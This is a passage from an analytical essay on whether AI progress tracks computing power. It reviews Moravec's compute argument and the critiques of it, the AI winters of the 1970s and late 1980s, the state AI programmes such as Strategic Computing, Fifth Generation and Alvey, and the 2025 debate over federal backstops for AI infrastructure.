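Computer chess is the closest thing to a comparison group, because companies including IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel lent their fastest machines to run chess programs. A winning program was good advertising. Between 1956 and 1997, the rating of chess programs rose from about 800, a beginner's level, to over 2,700, a world champion's level. Moravec attributed this to "a handful of good ideas", better collections of openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

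IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue had the chess-playing power of an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, roughly ten thousand times the computing power a typical AI program then had. Its general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS. In *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of the chart, Moravec plotted such special-purpose machines at the power an ordinary computer would need to imitate them.

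Moravec also cited Deep Blue in support of his estimate that the brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue had a thirtieth of that and played about as well as Kasparov, which fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction, so Deep Blue gives the estimate little support.

The contrast between chess and the rest of AI is better evidence, but chess differed in more than its hardware. Its prestige attracted talented programmers and chip designers as well as computers. It also has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, and looking further ahead reliably improves play. Wlodzislaw Duch, another reader who replied to the 1998 paper, pointed out that finding the right structure for a program is fairly simple in chess, harder in go and harder still in everyday thinking. He added that Japan's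 Fifth Generation project had heavily emphasized the speed of its machines and that "not much came out of it". Chess shows what compute can do once researchers have a method that can use it, but it is poor evidence that AI researchers of the 1970s had such methods for vision or language.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy made much the same objection within weeks of the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, where Moravec was asking for a million times. McCarthy thought the computers of the time could reach it if they were programmed well enough, but he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase.

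Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own numbers to argue against it. If full vision takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would need about nine hours. If speed was all that was missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate a slow but working vision program.

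That is a strong argument against the claim that the methods already existed, but a weaker one against the claim that a lack of compute was holding back research, because someone who waits two days for each picture cannot test many ideas. In 1998 Moravec described programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to find objects in clutter. He wrote that much more elaborate experiments were out of reach because "research careers are too short" and computer memories too small.

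Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) asks whether McCarthy was right about theory but wrong about scale. Moravec's recent comments lend some support to that reading. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that in April 2026 he gave his first interview in many years. Moravec said that AI was broadly on the path he had predicted. But he had expected engineers to design it in modules, each coded for a particular ability, and had not taken neural networks seriously, even though Geoffrey Hinton was developing them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. Faster computers were necessary, and neural networks made the best use of them.

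### Hanson's questions about who needed the compute

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress in Moravec's argument. If it was the median researcher's, sponsors could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed figures for those machines between 1960 and 1990, but he had given them only for typical machines. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

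Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer and that the Connection Machine was a poor substitute. A handful of AI laboratories had received models with 4,096 processors. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on one, but because the processors were slow to exchange data, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. Concentrating all the field's equipment at 1 per cent of its sites would have multiplied their power by 100, a gain of about seven years, but Moravec thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would still give each of them ten times as much, which by Moravec's logic would have sped up progress.

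Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Progress had followed hardware in fields such as chess, image analysis and speech, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by compute. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew about the world. Moravec answered that they had made "a giant mistake" by studying only conscious thought, since most intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computing and accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec never answered this directly. He said that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but that under the conditions of the time, compute determined the pace of progress.

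### Trading researchers for computers

A few days later Moravec turned this intuition into a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation delivers 100 MIPS in year 1, that full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. The sponsor can dismiss researchers and divide the same $100 million computing budget among those who remain.

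| Researchers | Computing budget for each, per year | Power compared with a standard workstation | Year in which full AI becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 100× | 14 |

A workstation has to become a million times as powerful, which takes about 20 doublings. Each doubling of a researcher's budget saves one year, so with N researchers the wait is about 20 − log₂(1,000/N) years. Moravec left the dismissed researchers' salaries unspent, but spending them on computers too would save at most about one more year.

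The dates hold only if the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in time, and the model has no term for discovery. A thousand people working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, while ten people working for 14 years put in 140. To do the same work, each of the ten would have to do about 140 times as much per year as each of the thousand. Moravec did not believe that they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He thereby conceded that progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on compute.

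Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with given computers would complete in a year. Without one, the model could imply absurd things. If adding researchers never reduced what each one achieved, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec also left out algorithmic progress, since the target stays at 100 million MIPS no matter how much the methods improve.

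In Moravec's model, if the price of computing halved every two years instead of every year, the thousand researchers would have to wait until about year 40, and the ten until about year 27. Concentrating the budget would then save 13 years instead of six, so slower hardware progress makes it more valuable to pool compute. If prices stopped falling altogether, the required machine would always cost $100 billion a year. Moravec thought that nobody would pay for a crash programme. He told another reader that spending more money brought "merely linear increases" while waiting brought exponential ones, and that he was happy to wait.

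### What it would take for the stall to recur

During the earlier stall, budgets fell while computing got cheaper. Today, rising spending contributes more to the growth of the largest systems than better chips do. If Moravec was right that AI improves at the pace of its hardware, progress would slow but not stop when spending levelled off, as long as chips kept improving.

The 1990s resemble that situation more closely than the years when AI machines ran at 1 MIPS. AI researchers in the 1990s spent a roughly constant amount per machine, and the power of each machine doubled every year as computing got cheaper. AI chips now improve more slowly, so a project with a fixed budget would double its compute about every 21 months.

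For compute per project to stall again while chips keep improving, each project's budget would have to shrink by about a third every year, leaving less than 2 per cent of it after a decade. Such a decline is possible, since the price of AI researchers' machines fell almost that fast between the 1960s and the 1980s, but that happened as researchers moved from shared mainframes to desktop machines. AI companies have instead been combining chips into ever larger systems. A stall is more likely to come from budgets and price-performance levelling off together. A developer could also repeat the old dilution of compute internally by dividing a fixed stock of chips among more and more products, leaving less for each experiment.

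In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025), who works on AI evaluation, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same texts. Albanie argues that if Moravec is right, AI is not approaching a plateau, because the hardware due in the next few years will far exceed that of 2025. By the same reasoning, a plateau would become likely once hardware deliveries slowed.

Even if compute growth stopped completely, researchers would be far better equipped than they were in 1976, when Moravec thought computers were a million times too slow to match a brain. The largest AI systems of 2024 ran at about 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly a million times faster than his later, higher estimate of the brain's speed. Developers could go on testing new ideas at that scale for years. The decades at 1 MIPS are a poor guide to how much they would achieve without still larger machines, because no AI program then ran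 at anything close to the speed of a brain.

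## What the downturns of the 1970s and late 1980s cut, and why

Moravec's account implies that computers were too weak, so results disappointed and sponsors stopped paying. In both of the downturns usually called AI winters, disappointment came before most of the cuts. But sponsors and customers mostly blamed the methods, or the cost of using them, and computers kept getting cheaper throughout. Historians also disagree about whether the earlier winter happened.

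### Machine translation loses its sponsors

The first big cut was to machine translation, which American agencies had funded since the 1950s. In 1964 the president of the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, known as ALPAC, to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on the subject. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the members knew of no general scientific text that a machine had translated without human help, and expected none soon. They also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. Human translators were plentiful, and one government service charged $16 per thousand words. Unedited machine output was cheaper but read badly, and correcting it often made it more expensive than a satisfactory human translation. ALPAC (1966) recommended research on language and machine aids for human translators instead.

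Faster computers would have reduced only the part of the cost that was already low. Lehmann's *Machine Translation Resurrected* mentions the cumbersome hardware of the early years, but also grammars and dictionaries that were "totally inadequate".

Lehmann, who worked on machine translation, remembered the money ending abruptly. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the committee stopped substantial American funding for about twenty years. Nelson's article describes a slower decline. The agencies had been losing faith and trimming budgets for four or five years before the report came out, so the committee ended support that sponsors were already withdrawing.

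### Lighthill and the request for a bigger computer

In Britain, part of the argument was over a computer. Researchers at Edinburgh, the country's leading AI centre, were pressing for a DEC-10, the machine most of their American colleagues used. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent survey, which became the main part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

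Lighthill accepted work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but he saw little value in the robots and general problem-solvers that were supposed to connect the two. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program searching for a proof or a plan has to consider sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each added step. With ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Programs did well only when people had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem.

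Lighthill's view is close to the opposite of Moravec's, and the success of brute-force search in chess later counted against it. Lighthill also conceded that limited computer power was one reason robots still worked in toy worlds of coloured blocks. But the Americans already had the DEC-10 that Edinburgh wanted, and he found the results of robot research disappointing everywhere, so giving Edinburgh one would probably not have changed his mind.

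According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), the council cut its AI funding, and British AI took about ten years to recover.

### What ARPA cut

American AI depended on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the military to funding research of direct use to it. (Haigh dates the explicit limit on ARPA to 1973.)

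Accounts differ on what followed. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes Moravec's recollection that researchers had kept promising more than they could deliver, until ARPA decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999), a history of government support for computing, states that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much" around 1970, although ARPA began to demand more reports and more tangible results.

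Both can be true if DARPA ended particular projects while continuing to fund the laboratories. It committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition, then dropped a planned second five years. One of the systems, HARPY, came close to the original targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it, and some of the agency's managers considered the programme a failure. After the Lighthill report, an American panel raised some of the same questions about AI, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. That hurt SRI, a Californian institute that had committed heavily to robots. Phillips says DARPA's AI funding began a general decline in the late 1970s, and attributes this to a lack of clearly useful military results.

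None of these decisions followed a stall in hardware progress. Individual researchers may well have had less computer time after losing a contract, but the cut would have caused that shortage.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. He looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Membership rose from 1,241 in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23 per cent a year through the supposed worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. References to AI in books also rose steadily through the decade, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age.

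Haigh thinks the story of a winter came from the few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA money, because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. But Nils Nilsson, one of those insiders, who worked at SRI and Stanford, agrees with him about the funding and calls roughly 1975 to 1985 a boom. Nilsson (2013) writes in *Boomtimes* that basic research had difficulties in the 1970s, but the promise of applications sustained the overall level of support from government and industry.

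SIGART's membership measures interest in AI, not funding, and many members probably did no AI research. Even so, interest plainly grew, which rules out a winter in the full sense. The membership figures also fit the dilution Moravec complained of. If funding had stayed level while the number of people sharing it grew as fast as SIGART, each would have ended up with nearly two-thirds less. People could therefore have faced a severe shortage even if no sponsor had cut funding.

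### The expert-systems bust

Almost nobody disputes the second downturn. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hand-written if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, drafted rules, tested them and went back to the specialist when the program made a mistake. The most famous expert system, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

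Companies rushed to copy this success. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Public funding also grew, partly out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project. According to the National Research Council, American federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

The expert systems turned out to be brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, so somebody had to rewrite the rules whenever a company's products or practices changed. Firms had bought the systems to replace scarce experts, but maintaining them required AI specialists, who were even scarcer. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and the software beneath them. Few companies could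 afford that many, particularly since the shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

The software companies had also misjudged what customers would pay for. Many sold "shells", which contained the machinery for applying rules but no rules. Senator explains that customers wanted finished products for their own industry because gathering the knowledge was the main expense. Some systems worked but saved little because they automated only a small part of a job, such as diagnosis, which takes up a small part of a doctor's time. Many systems also did not connect properly with the databases and other software that companies already ran.

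A faster computer would not have solved these problems. It could have applied the 480 rules more quickly, but people would still have had to conduct interviews and notice when the product range changed. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which began at about the same time, also as a bold academic idea of disputed practicality. Start-ups with close ties to universities sold both. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, while the expert systems industry collapsed. Both industries could buy the same computers, so hardware is a poor explanation for the difference.

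Limited computing power did hold back the alternative to hand-written rules, which was to let programs learn from data. By 1984 IBM had a statistical speech recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but it needed a mainframe running overnight to process a single sentence, Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). Weak hardware therefore helps explain why nothing better was ready when expert systems disappointed, and perhaps why the slump lasted as long as it did, but it does not explain why customers stopped buying.

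### How cheaper computing ruined the AI hardware business

Hardware did cause one part of the industry to fail, because computers improved too fast. Around 1980, fifteen researchers at the MIT AI laboratory shared one machine with two megabytes of memory. Symbolics, which several people from the laboratory helped found, offered each programmer a whole computer with a processor designed to run Lisp, the language of most AI research. Its co-founder Dan Weinreb later explained the company's failure in posts collected as *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* (Weinreb).

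Sun, Apollo and others began to sell general-purpose workstations with processors from big chipmakers such as Intel and Motorola. These processors kept getting faster and cheaper because so many other customers bought them. Symbolics designed its own chips and could not keep up. Programmers then found ways to run Lisp well on ordinary processors. These were "not quite as good as ours", Weinreb wrote, "but good enough for most purposes". Unix, the workstations' operating system, also gained a large stock of software, and customers did not want an expensive second computer that could not run it. Symbolics had hoped that other firms would build products on its machines, but only the design-software company ICAD did.

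Symbolics's revenue rose until 1986 and then fell, and the company lost money from 1987 to 1989. Sales were already falling before the backlash against expert systems, which Weinreb dates to about 1988. The backlash then removed one reason to buy a Lisp machine, and DARPA's cuts in the late 1980s took away research customers. Symbolics had also signed long leases on offices and a factory for growth that didn't happen. Weinreb admits the company was badly managed and slow to notice its rivals, but the other makers of Lisp machines lost their market as well.

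Federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, so the commercial decline came before the government cuts. Researchers who switched to workstations got about as much computing power as before for less money, as in Moravec's figures for the 1980s, and their savings came out of the hardware makers' revenue.

A slowdown in price-performance gains would have helped Symbolics, because its customers would have had less reason to switch. A similar slowdown may help owners of AI chips in the late 2020s. If new chips stopped getting cheaper, old ones would keep their value for longer, which matters to companies that have borrowed to buy them. But as Senator points out, most of the specialised machines of the 1980s were bought in small numbers by research laboratories, whereas today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and fit into the rest of the computing industry. A cheap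 general-purpose rival is much harder to imagine now.

### How deep the second winter was, and how long

After the bust, start-ups could no longer raise money, and companies closed or renamed their AI groups. Universities changed less. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

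| Measure | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in English-language books | Peaked in the 1980s; below a third of the peak by 2010 and still falling | Haigh |
| Attendance at AI conferences | Peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, recovered fully in the early 2010s | Haigh |
| Papers at the main conference for AI systems in actual use | 30 in 1989, 16 in 1993, 18 in 1996 | Senator |
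| AI-related patents granted in the United States | About 100 in 1985, more than 900 in 1996 | National Research Council |
| AI publications and funding in South Korea | Rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s | Haigh |

The length of the winter depends on the measure. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, while Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. Mentions in books probably exaggerate it, because researchers avoided the tarnished name and called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. A change in the rules on patenting algorithms contributed to the increase in patents, so they probably understate the winter. Still, the patents suggest that companies kept putting AI methods into larger products after they had stopped advertising them.

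The expert-systems companies declined slowly. Other companies bought two of the four best-known firms, Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999. Of the other two, Teknowledge lasted until some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Evidence from Korea also makes it doubtful that the winter was worldwide, though English-language historians have hardly looked outside the United States and Britain.

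### Three ways a boom can end

In a paper for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Senator asks whether the boom in large language models will end like the one in expert systems. He distinguishes three possible endings. In *disillusionment*, a technology fails to meet inflated expectations, research funding dries up, companies close their pilot projects, and researchers stop using the word "AI" in proposals. The expert systems boom ended this way. In *realism*, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can do and use it as one component among others. In *explosion*, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

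He finds some similarities between the two booms. Both technologies capture human knowledge, expert systems through interviews and language models through training on text from the internet, and both came to dominate AI research. AAAI's conference had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles in 1980. Papers naming language models went from two in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The differences are at least as large. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Language models also learn from data, which largely avoids the interviewing that made expert systems so expensive to build.

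Senator thinks, and hopes, that realism is the most likely ending. He gives no probabilities, his three categories mostly sort outcomes after the fact, and he was writing in 2025, before the steep rise in AI companies' revenue in 2026. His scheme is still useful here because all three endings depend on how results compare with expectations, not on the supply of computing power. A compute slowdown would affect the outcome only through that comparison. If investors have paid for a large gain in capability and get a small one, they may withdraw even though the small gain is real progress.

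Today's sponsors would not necessarily withdraw. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to its sponsors' changes of mind: a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had no products that might attract other backers. The first two apply again today, but AI now has such products. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a talk, Haigh contrasts government-funded AI that rarely left the laboratory with investor-funded AI in wide use.

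### Computing power and the order of events

Moravec's figures for typical AI machines don't fit well with the idea that AI's fortunes follow its hardware. SIGART's membership nearly tripled in the 1970s and the field boomed in the 1980s, although the machines got no faster. Growth in compute also did not prevent the one AI winter that nearly everyone accepts, since attendance at AI conferences kept falling for most of the 1990s while the machines improved quickly.

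Defenders of the compute-starvation account can argue that weak computers produced weak programs, and that sponsors lost patience years later. This is plausible for robot vision and speech. It is less plausible for machine translation, where ALPAC objected largely on grounds of cost and need, and it fails for expert systems, which had enough computing power to do what their makers designed them to do.

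We can't use the two downturns to estimate how likely a compute slowdown is to cause a winter. For that, we would need a set of past slowdowns in AI computing and a count of how many led to winters. Historians picked out these two episodes because funding collapsed, or seemed to, and one of them may not have been a winter. Neither began when computers stopped improving. The cases are better evidence about how disappointment leads to cuts, though the size of the cuts varied widely. British AI lost most of a decade, while the biggest American laboratories kept most of their money but had to write more reports.

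## The state AI programmes of the 1980s and governments as funders of last resort

When private investors lose interest in a technology, governments sometimes keep paying for it. In the early 1980s the United States, Japan, Britain and the European Community each started a large computing programme with AI among its aims. All four were under way when customers began to abandon expert systems, so they offer some evidence on whether states would keep funding AI through a slump in the late 2020s.

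### The programmes and what they cost

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the first of the state AI programmes, the Fifth Generation project, in 1982 to build computers that could understand speech, reason and explain their conclusions. Companies lent engineers, and the government paid for everything. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff as about 100 young engineers.

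DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a programme that aimed to achieve "machine intelligence" through better chips, parallel computers (machines with many processors working at once) and AI software. Roland and Shiman (2002), in their book *Strategic Computing*, put its ten-year cost at $1,000,417,775.68.

Britain announced the Alvey programme in 1983. The minister told Parliament of the industry's alarm at "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, gives Alvey's budget as £350 million over five years. The state paid about £200 million and companies paid the rest. Keliher asks why a government that preached withdrawal from the market was spending the money at all.

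American computer and chip companies also set up a joint laboratory in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its best-known AI project was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form a program could reason with. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Cyc received 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures probably describe all of MCC, since 400 people working for ten years would be 4,000 person-years, twice what Cyc's leader, Doug Lenat, thought the job needed. MCC's member companies paid for it, and the federal government helped mainly by relaxing antitrust law, although Haigh calls MCC government-sponsored.

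| Programme | Main years | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–93 | $1.0 billion | $100 million |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | $417 million | $38 million |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–88 | $525 million, about $300 million of it public | $105 million, about $60 million of it public |
| MCC (American companies) | 1984–94 | Perhaps $500 million | Perhaps $50 million |

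These figures are in dollars of the time, converted at $1.50 to the pound and Ishikawa's implied rate of 130 yen to the dollar. A dollar bought nearly twice as many yen in the project's early years, so the Japanese figure is probably too high. The European Community's ESPRIT programme, which began in 1984, was much bigger, at around $5.6 billion, but it also covered chips, software and factory automation, and AI was a small part of it.

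None of these programmes could have replaced the private money. In 1985, when companies put about $1 billion into expert systems, Strategic Computing received $68 million. Its funding peaked in 1988 at $132 million, much of it for hardware.

### Selling machine intelligence to Congress

Robert Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing as head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to raise the general level of the technology and see what uses became possible. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for things they could use. Cooper's view prevailed in the plan, which promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Roland and Shiman think Kahn's view of research was more realistic, but that the programme would never have existed without Cooper's promises.

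Fear of Japan also increased support for government funding of AI. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with expert systems, campaigned for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle programme. He warned that Japan would otherwise overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles.

All three military applications needed expert systems far larger than any that existed. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, reproduces DARPA's targets of 30,000 rules, with 12,000 applied each second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. Producing the 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had taken twenty person-years. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years, however fast the computers were.

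### The cuts of 1986

Strategic Computing ran short of money before anyone had judged whether its AI was a success. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law requiring automatic spending cuts to reduce the budget deficit. He exempted military pay and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defence programme, so other defence research lost more. The budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million between January and July 1986.

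Funding for work on parallel computers fell most, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while AI research lost under a tenth of its budget. Some of the applications projects never received the parallel machines they expected, and programmers had fewer machines for developing software. The sponsor's spending cuts therefore left AI projects short of compute for a brief period.

The cuts are a weak explanation for the programme's failure to reach its main goal, though they may explain why particular projects fell short. Some insiders told Roland and Shiman that the cuts kept the whole programme from achieving more. But by 1988 an improved version of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer, could sustain 2 to 10 billion operations a second on large problems, and researchers still could not build a general-purpose expert system. *ARPA and SCI* concludes that AI had far too little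 computing power to do anything useful, and no methods that could have used more.

### DARPA keeps the computers and drops the AI

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, was more sceptical of AI than his predecessors. He compared them to swimmers, who choose a destination and struggle towards it against the current, and thought an agency with a small budget should wait for a wave, like a surfer. He agreed that computers were too slow for AI, but thought the lack of ideas mattered more and that working harder with existing methods would not make up for it.

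When researchers at Carnegie Mellon presented three years of measured progress in speech, language and autonomous navigation, Schwartz replied that he saw no new ideas. DARPA's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and Schwartz cancelled the self-driving vehicle that the agency had promised Congress.

The pilot's assistant survived longer but in a worse form. After it did well in a demonstration in March 1988, DARPA, under pressure to show results, ordered the air force to stop experimenting and produce something that would work in an existing aircraft. The engineers fell back on conservative technology. Officials called the system demonstrated in 1992 an "unqualified success", but no such assistant had entered operational use by the end of the decade.

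Schwartz thought parallel computing was the opportunity to pursue, and gave it what money he could. Stephen Squires, who managed the work, wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. The original Strategic Computing plan had treated fast computers as a means to machine intelligence, but Squires now looked for problems that suited the computers, such as weather forecasting, drug design and nuclear fusion. Roland and Shiman describe his proposal as Strategic Computing without AI.

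This new programme, high-performance computing, soon outgrew the old one. For the 1992 budget year the White House requested $638 million for it across several agencies, $149 million more than the year before. Federal support for fast computers was growing while AI lost its priority. A government may want more computing power without wanting more AI, and AI could lose its priority again if scientific or military computing looked like the better investment.

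Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 without an announcement. "Only the accountants noticed," Roland and Shiman write. DARPA had published no annual report on the programme after 1988, had drafted a plan for a second phase but never released it, and had gradually stopped mentioning the programme to Congress. Congress never asked for a full account of what the billion dollars had bought.

### What survived

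Speech recognition did best. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise a thousand words with 95 per cent accuracy. Schwartz had doubts about the university's work, but he increased the speech budget because the researchers were creating standard tests of progress. When DARPA's money ended, the speech group at MIT found commercial partners.

He also spared Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle project, partly because of the prestige of its professor, Takeo Kanade. The 1986 cuts had left the university with one vehicle instead of five, and Navlab never did what DARPA had promised Congress it would. *ARPA and SCI* nevertheless links this work to DARPA's later races for driverless cars and then to Waymo's robotaxis.

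Another survivor, a logistics planner called DART, helped the army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. DARPA's director at the time later claimed that within months it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. As the same review points out, that may reflect the cost of moving an army as much as the value of the AI. DARPA also estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped a hundred people earn doctorates in computer science. Schwartz cut funding for expert systems, but he also started funding work on neural networks and machine learning because he wanted new approaches.

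The Fifth Generation project produced working parallel computers, one with 512 processors, but few commercial results. The IPSJ Computer Museum dates the project's end to 1992. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, give March 1995, probably because they include a smaller follow-on phase. They defend the project by arguing that MITI meant it as basic research to benefit the whole world and never as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. Foreign governments had assumed the opposite when they funded their own programmes. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research, particularly in getting companies and universities to work together.

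According to *Fifth Generation Computer*, an online encyclopaedia entry, MITI went on to back a neural-network project in the 1990s with similar funding.

Britain cut back more sharply. A committee of officials and academics asked for $1.5 billion to extend Alvey (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*), but it got a programme of about £84 million over five years, plus access to European money. A minister conceded in April 1988 that "There was no follow-up to the Alvey" (Hansard, 1988), though a later minister called the smaller programme its successor (Hansard, *Alvey Programme*). Public support fell from about £40 million a year to £17 million. In 1990 the government provided another £34 million for safety-critical software, parallel processing and distributed computing (Hansard, 1990), so the new money, as in America, went to computing in general.

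Alvey projects already under way were to continue until 1991–92, another minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988). Brian Oakley, who directed the programme until 1987, argues in *Look Back in Alvey* that paying for research is not enough to create a high-technology industry. He credits Alvey with training skilled people and bringing universities and companies together. ESPRIT had never depended on AI, so disappointment with AI did not threaten it. It lasted until 1998, when the European Union replaced it with a broader programme. MCC began to break up in 1994 and passed Cyc to a private company, which has since expanded it to 30 million rules.

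Governments therefore kept some AI research going through the slump, mostly in fields where researchers could measure progress or had a customer. They did not step in to replace private money as it left. They had joined the boom alongside companies, and DARPA cut its AI funding within a year or two of the market's collapse.

### The 2025 argument over a backstop

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, publicly suggested that the US government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as quoted by The Edge Singapore. According to Storyboard18, she had in mind a government promise to repay lenders if OpenAI did not, which would lead them to charge less interest and lend more against the same amount of the company's own money.

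Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She said that the word "backstop" had muddied her point that industrial capacity "requires the private sector and government playing their part", as quoted in Wheeler's *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (2025). The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that "there will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that the country had at least five leading AI developers, so the failure of one would not be a disaster. On 7 November officials said that a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

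OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) notes that OpenAI had recently asked for data centres and their equipment to qualify for federal manufacturing incentives. Unlike guarantees, such incentives leave lenders with the risk of default, but they use public money to make construction cheaper.

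Senator Elizabeth Warren treated the two requests as parts of one campaign. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) released on 18 November, she asked the White House whether it planned to prop up AI companies. In January 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to share its losses with the public. She called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries, but she objected to using them to protect rich executives and investors.

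### Public commitments beside private spending

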